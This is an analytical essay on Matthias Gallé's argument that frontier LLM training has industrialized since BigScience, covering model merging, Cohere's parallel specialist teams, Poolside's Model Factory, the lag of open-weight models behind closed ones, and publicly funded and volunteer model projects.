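On January 22, 2025, Gallé gave a seminar at the University of Edinburgh about how the training of large models had changed since BigScience. There seems to be no public recording or slides, so only the abstract is known. The university's Generative AI Laboratory (GAIL) published it in an announcement titled *The industrialization of Large Language Model training*. The abstract is brief and in the third person, but it is the clearest statement of Gallé's own view on organization.

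### The industrialization argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. BigScience showed that it was feasible to build a model with 176 billion parameters. It was a "proof of concept".
2. Two and a half years later, only "a handful" of models with more than 100 billion parameters existed.
3. Developers, researchers, investors and governments were all very interested in such models, so a lack of demand can't explain this.
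4. Specialized knowledge is therefore not enough. "Contrary to initial assumptions", cutting-edge models also depend on large, coordinated teams with dedicated resources.

Gallé calls this change industrialization.

The count of models is imprecise. By January 2025, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Cohere had each released the weights of at least one model above 100 billion parameters, and the closed labs had presumably trained others. But these were all companies with full-time teams, so a more careful count would have supported the conclusion equally well.

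A more serious difficulty is that large models could have been scarce for other reasons. Many builders may have found they didn't need so many parameters. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the company's 111-billion-parameter model, includes scores for two of Meta's models. The newer one, with 70 billion parameters, beat the older one, with 405 billion, on two of five standard tests and came within three points of it on two others. Chips were also expensive, and even a well-organized team could not have trained a large model without them. Gallé's phrase "dedicated resources" covers money as well as staff, so the argument doesn't show how much of the problem was organizational.

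### Did Gallé change position?

The seminar sounds like a retreat from 2021, when Gallé and six others hoped that BigScience would provide a blueprint for large AI research projects, since hardly anyone has repeated that proof of concept. The abstract uses the phrase "contrary to initial assumptions" but doesn't specify whose assumptions they were. They may have been those of BigScience's founders, or of the many people who thought such models would become common once the recipe was public.

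But Gallé had already endorsed much of this diagnosis in the 2022 retrospective, which called for program managers and acknowledged how much BigScience owed to Hugging Face's staff. Even the 2021 article's comparison with CERN fits the later view, because CERN is much more like a coordinated team with dedicated resources than BigScience was.

Gallé's view of organization therefore seems to have hardened rather than reversed. The bigger difference is the abstract's lack of any argument for openness. It doesn't mention who should be able to inspect a model or who decides which research gets shared, the questions that motivated the 2021 article. This is weak evidence that his values changed, because a seminar notice has room for only one topic.

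### Model merging

Gallé's example of a research opportunity in this new environment was model merging, which means combining the parameters of separately trained models into one model. The simplest method is a weighted average:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_Nθ_N

Here θ₁ to θ_N are the parameters of the N models, and α₁ to α_N are non-negative weightings that add up to 1. The models must have the same structure, so that each parameter in one model has a counterpart in the others.

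Suppose that one team trains a copy of a model to write code, while another trains a second copy to translate. Consider just two of the billions of parameters. Training has set them to 2.0 and 0.4 in the coding model, and to 1.0 and 0.8 in the translation model. With weightings of 0.6 for coding and 0.4 for translation, the merged values are:

- 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.6
- 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56

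If the merged model translates badly, the teams can try equal weightings, which give 1.5 and 0.6, without retraining. If they had trained a single model on both tasks, they would have had to agree on the mixture of data beforehand and retrain if they got it wrong. However, someone has to test every merge, because averaging the models' parameters does not necessarily average their abilities.

A month before the seminar, *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (Khalifa, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reported a merging experiment with much larger models than most earlier work had used. Gallé is the last of its nine authors, a position that in this field often goes to a senior researcher. The experiment used 16 versions of a 104-billion-parameter model, all by-products of development that developers usually throw away. Half came from training on example answers and half from later training on preferences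 between answers. Versions that were better at code tended to be worse at following instructions.

The researchers then used an evolutionary search program to choose the 16 weightings. In each of 50 rounds it proposed a set of weightings, merged the models, measured the result on the chosen tests and used the scores to guide later proposals. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Skills tested | Best single model | Merge with equal weightings | Merge with searched weightings |
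|---|---|---|---|
| Code and following instructions | 64.8 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Code and multi-step reasoning | 40.5 | 42.7 | 44.4 |
| General knowledge and following instructions | 50.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Code, following instructions and mathematics | 69.9 | 70.0 | 72.1 |

These gains are modest, and they are probably slightly overstated because the program chose the weightings using the same tests on which the researchers reported the scores. On two tests not used in the search, merges with the chosen weightings did about as well as merges with equal weightings.

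A version trained only on code scored zero on the reasoning test because it answered every question with a program. Surprisingly, the best merge for code and reasoning still gave it a weighting of 0.09, more than an equal share (0.0625). A model's own scores were thus a poor guide to its value in a merge.

Khalifa and colleagues estimate that the search took about 10% of the computation needed for one round of the two kinds of training. The estimate is rough because it counts examples without allowing for their length. It also leaves out the computation used to train the 16 models, which the company already had.

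### Parallel teams at Cohere

Cohere used merging to organize people as well as to improve scores. It built Command A in four stages after the initial training on a large body of text:

1. Cohere trained one model to follow instructions.
2. It made six specialists from that model, for code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, mathematics, languages, and general work with long texts, and merged them.
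3. It trained six new specialists from the merged model, this time with rewards or comparisons between answers, and merged those.
4. It trained the result further to improve its style and fix problems that merging had caused.

Each team could choose its own methods and amount of data. Cohere used 500 separate measures to guide the final model and believes this would have been much less practical in a more centralized organization.

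The company set the weightings largely by hand, although Khalifa and colleagues had argued that hand-tuning was inferior. It did so because merging takes little compute but testing each merge on hundreds of measures takes a lot, and because the specialist models kept changing. An automatic search is easier to justify when there are only two or three tests.

Merging models might have eased a problem at BigScience, where groups had to wait for one another's work. Starting from a shared model, a group in one country could train a model specialized in its own languages while another group trained one on medical text, each at its own pace.

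Cohere's teams still had to coordinate a great deal. Some specialists damaged others, even through small differences in how their shared data was formatted. The teams therefore added some data from other fields to each specialist's training and tested merges that left out one specialist at a time. They concluded that consistency mattered more than maximizing each specialist's performance. The teams also shared an employer and a starting model, and merging had not made that model cheaper to train. An open collaboration would need someone to supply the starting model, enforce the formats and run the tests, which sounds much like the core team Gallé thinks is necessary.

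Splitting the work among specialist models has since become common. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe a shift in 2026 towards training many specialists and combining them into one model. The new method they highlight is distillation rather than averaging: one model learns from several specialist "teachers". The seminar's example of parallel work has therefore held up better than the averaging technique it used.

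### The artisan and the factory

Gallé has since moved to Poolside, which builds models for programming. On June 2, 2026, Gallé returned to Naver Labs Europe to speak about post-training, the work that turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. According to the announcement, Gallé has led post-training teams at both Cohere and Poolside. According to the abstract, the basic recipe looks much as it did in 2022, but the data, practice environments and sequence of training steps have become far more complex. The abstract lists two ways to manage this complexity, "the artisan and the model factory", but doesn't indicate which Gallé prefers.

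Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), published a week earlier, clearly favors building models industrially. Gallé and his dozens of co-authors expect teams that do so to pull further and further ahead of teams that work like craftspeople. They describe Poolside's "Model Factory", in which researchers record every experiment as code in one repository and can trace a piece of training text back to its source document. Research and production share the same components, and software restarts most failed runs without an engineer. AI agents also design and run some of the experiments.

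The factory seems to have made Poolside fast. After training the 226-billion-parameter Laguna M.1, the company took only five weeks to train and release the smaller, 33-billion-parameter Laguna XS.2. However, this is Poolside's own account of its methods, and it doesn't compare the company with a similar team working in the artisan style.

Poolside says about 60 people built the two models, while BigScience's organizers had traced direct contributions from 365 people. Of the conditions in Gallé's phrase "large, coordinated teams with dedicated resources", size may therefore matter least. Poolside did have much greater resources, training M.1 on 6,144 of Nvidia's H200 chips, while BLOOM's run used 384 older ones.

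The number of parameters understates this difference. BLOOM uses all 176 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas M.1 is a "mixture of experts" and activates only about 23 billion. But Poolside trained M.1 on more than 30 trillion tokens, compared with the 366 billion BigScience used for BLOOM. By the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training M.1 took roughly eleven times as much computation as training BLOOM.

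### Open weights without open collaboration

Models above 100 billion parameters are no longer rare. In its comparisons, Poolside used open-weight models from Mistral, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba with 123 billion to 397 billion parameters. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the investor Tunguz (2026) noted. The seminar's second premise is therefore out of date, but these models still support its conclusion because companies built all of them.

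They also compete fairly closely with closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. On its capability index, the average gap was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap may be wider on tests that developers cannot see. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, estimated it at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

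Industrialization has therefore not stopped people from getting strong models they can run and modify. Poolside has released the weights of both Laguna models under Apache 2.0, a freer licence than BLOOM's. Industrialization has done less for BigScience's other aims, which were to let outsiders see how a model was made and take part in making it. In *Poolside's Model Factory*, Brandizzi praises the company for explaining its engineering but points out that it doesn't reveal where its data come from. BigScience, by contrast, documented its sources in detail. Brandizzi blames European regulation for Poolside's silence, arguing that it forces a company to choose between commercial viability and scientific openness.

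This kind of access also depends on companies continuing to find it worthwhile. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability. A company that needs revenue to fund its next model may stop releasing weights if the releases start losing it customers.

### Publicly funded projects and volunteers

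The closest successors to BigScience are public projects with paid staff. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, and its larger version has 70 billion parameters. EuroLLM-22B, from a European consortium, has 22 billion. Both are much smaller than BLOOM, though parameter count is a poor measure of quality, as Meta's two models show.

OpenEuroLLM is a better test of whether money and formal organization are enough. It is a consortium of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres, coordinated by the Czech computational linguist Jan Hajič. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reported new datasets, shared software and a range of 2-billion-parameter models. The consortium planned an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer" and a larger one after that. It had secured time on four major European supercomputers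 but still needed more computing power for its final models.

This fits Gallé's thesis, but more because of resources than coordination. Hajič said building such a model within a large consortium was challenging, but singled out computing power as a significant remaining challenge. The small models were also deliberate experiments to guide later choices, so their size doesn't mean the project had failed.

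Builders of open models discussed the same problem at a summit in Lausanne. According to *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* (2026), an account by the Swiss university EPFL, some participants thought that only a small, tightly coordinated core team could make technical decisions quickly enough to train a leading model. Others stressed the value of a wide network of contributors who run experiments and extend models in parallel. The organizers concluded that the two positions were compatible and that the task was to combine "focused execution with open participation".

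That is a sensible answer, but it leaves out who pays the core team. Participants did identify part of the difficulty. Universities reward publications, while frontier models need engineers to maintain training software and shared infrastructure. Participants proposed treating these engineers as core intellectual contributors. They also complained that much of the most useful knowledge, including failed experiments, is shared informally instead of in papers. If so, "knowledge" was a bigger obstacle than Gallé's abstract implies, because other teams need more than a published model and paper to repeat the work.

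Volunteers have a clearer role in work on data and languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), which Gallé wrote with 15 others, recommends that policymakers support transparency, research and the creation of multilingual datasets. It discusses Aya, a project in which volunteers around the world wrote and checked training examples in their own languages. Cohere's research laboratory coordinated the project and trained the first Aya model, which had 13 billion parameters, from an existing Google model. Speakers of a language can contribute knowledge that a central team lacks without training a large model themselves.

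Aya was much smaller than BLOOM, and it is unclear whether any volunteer project has matched BLOOM's size since 2022.
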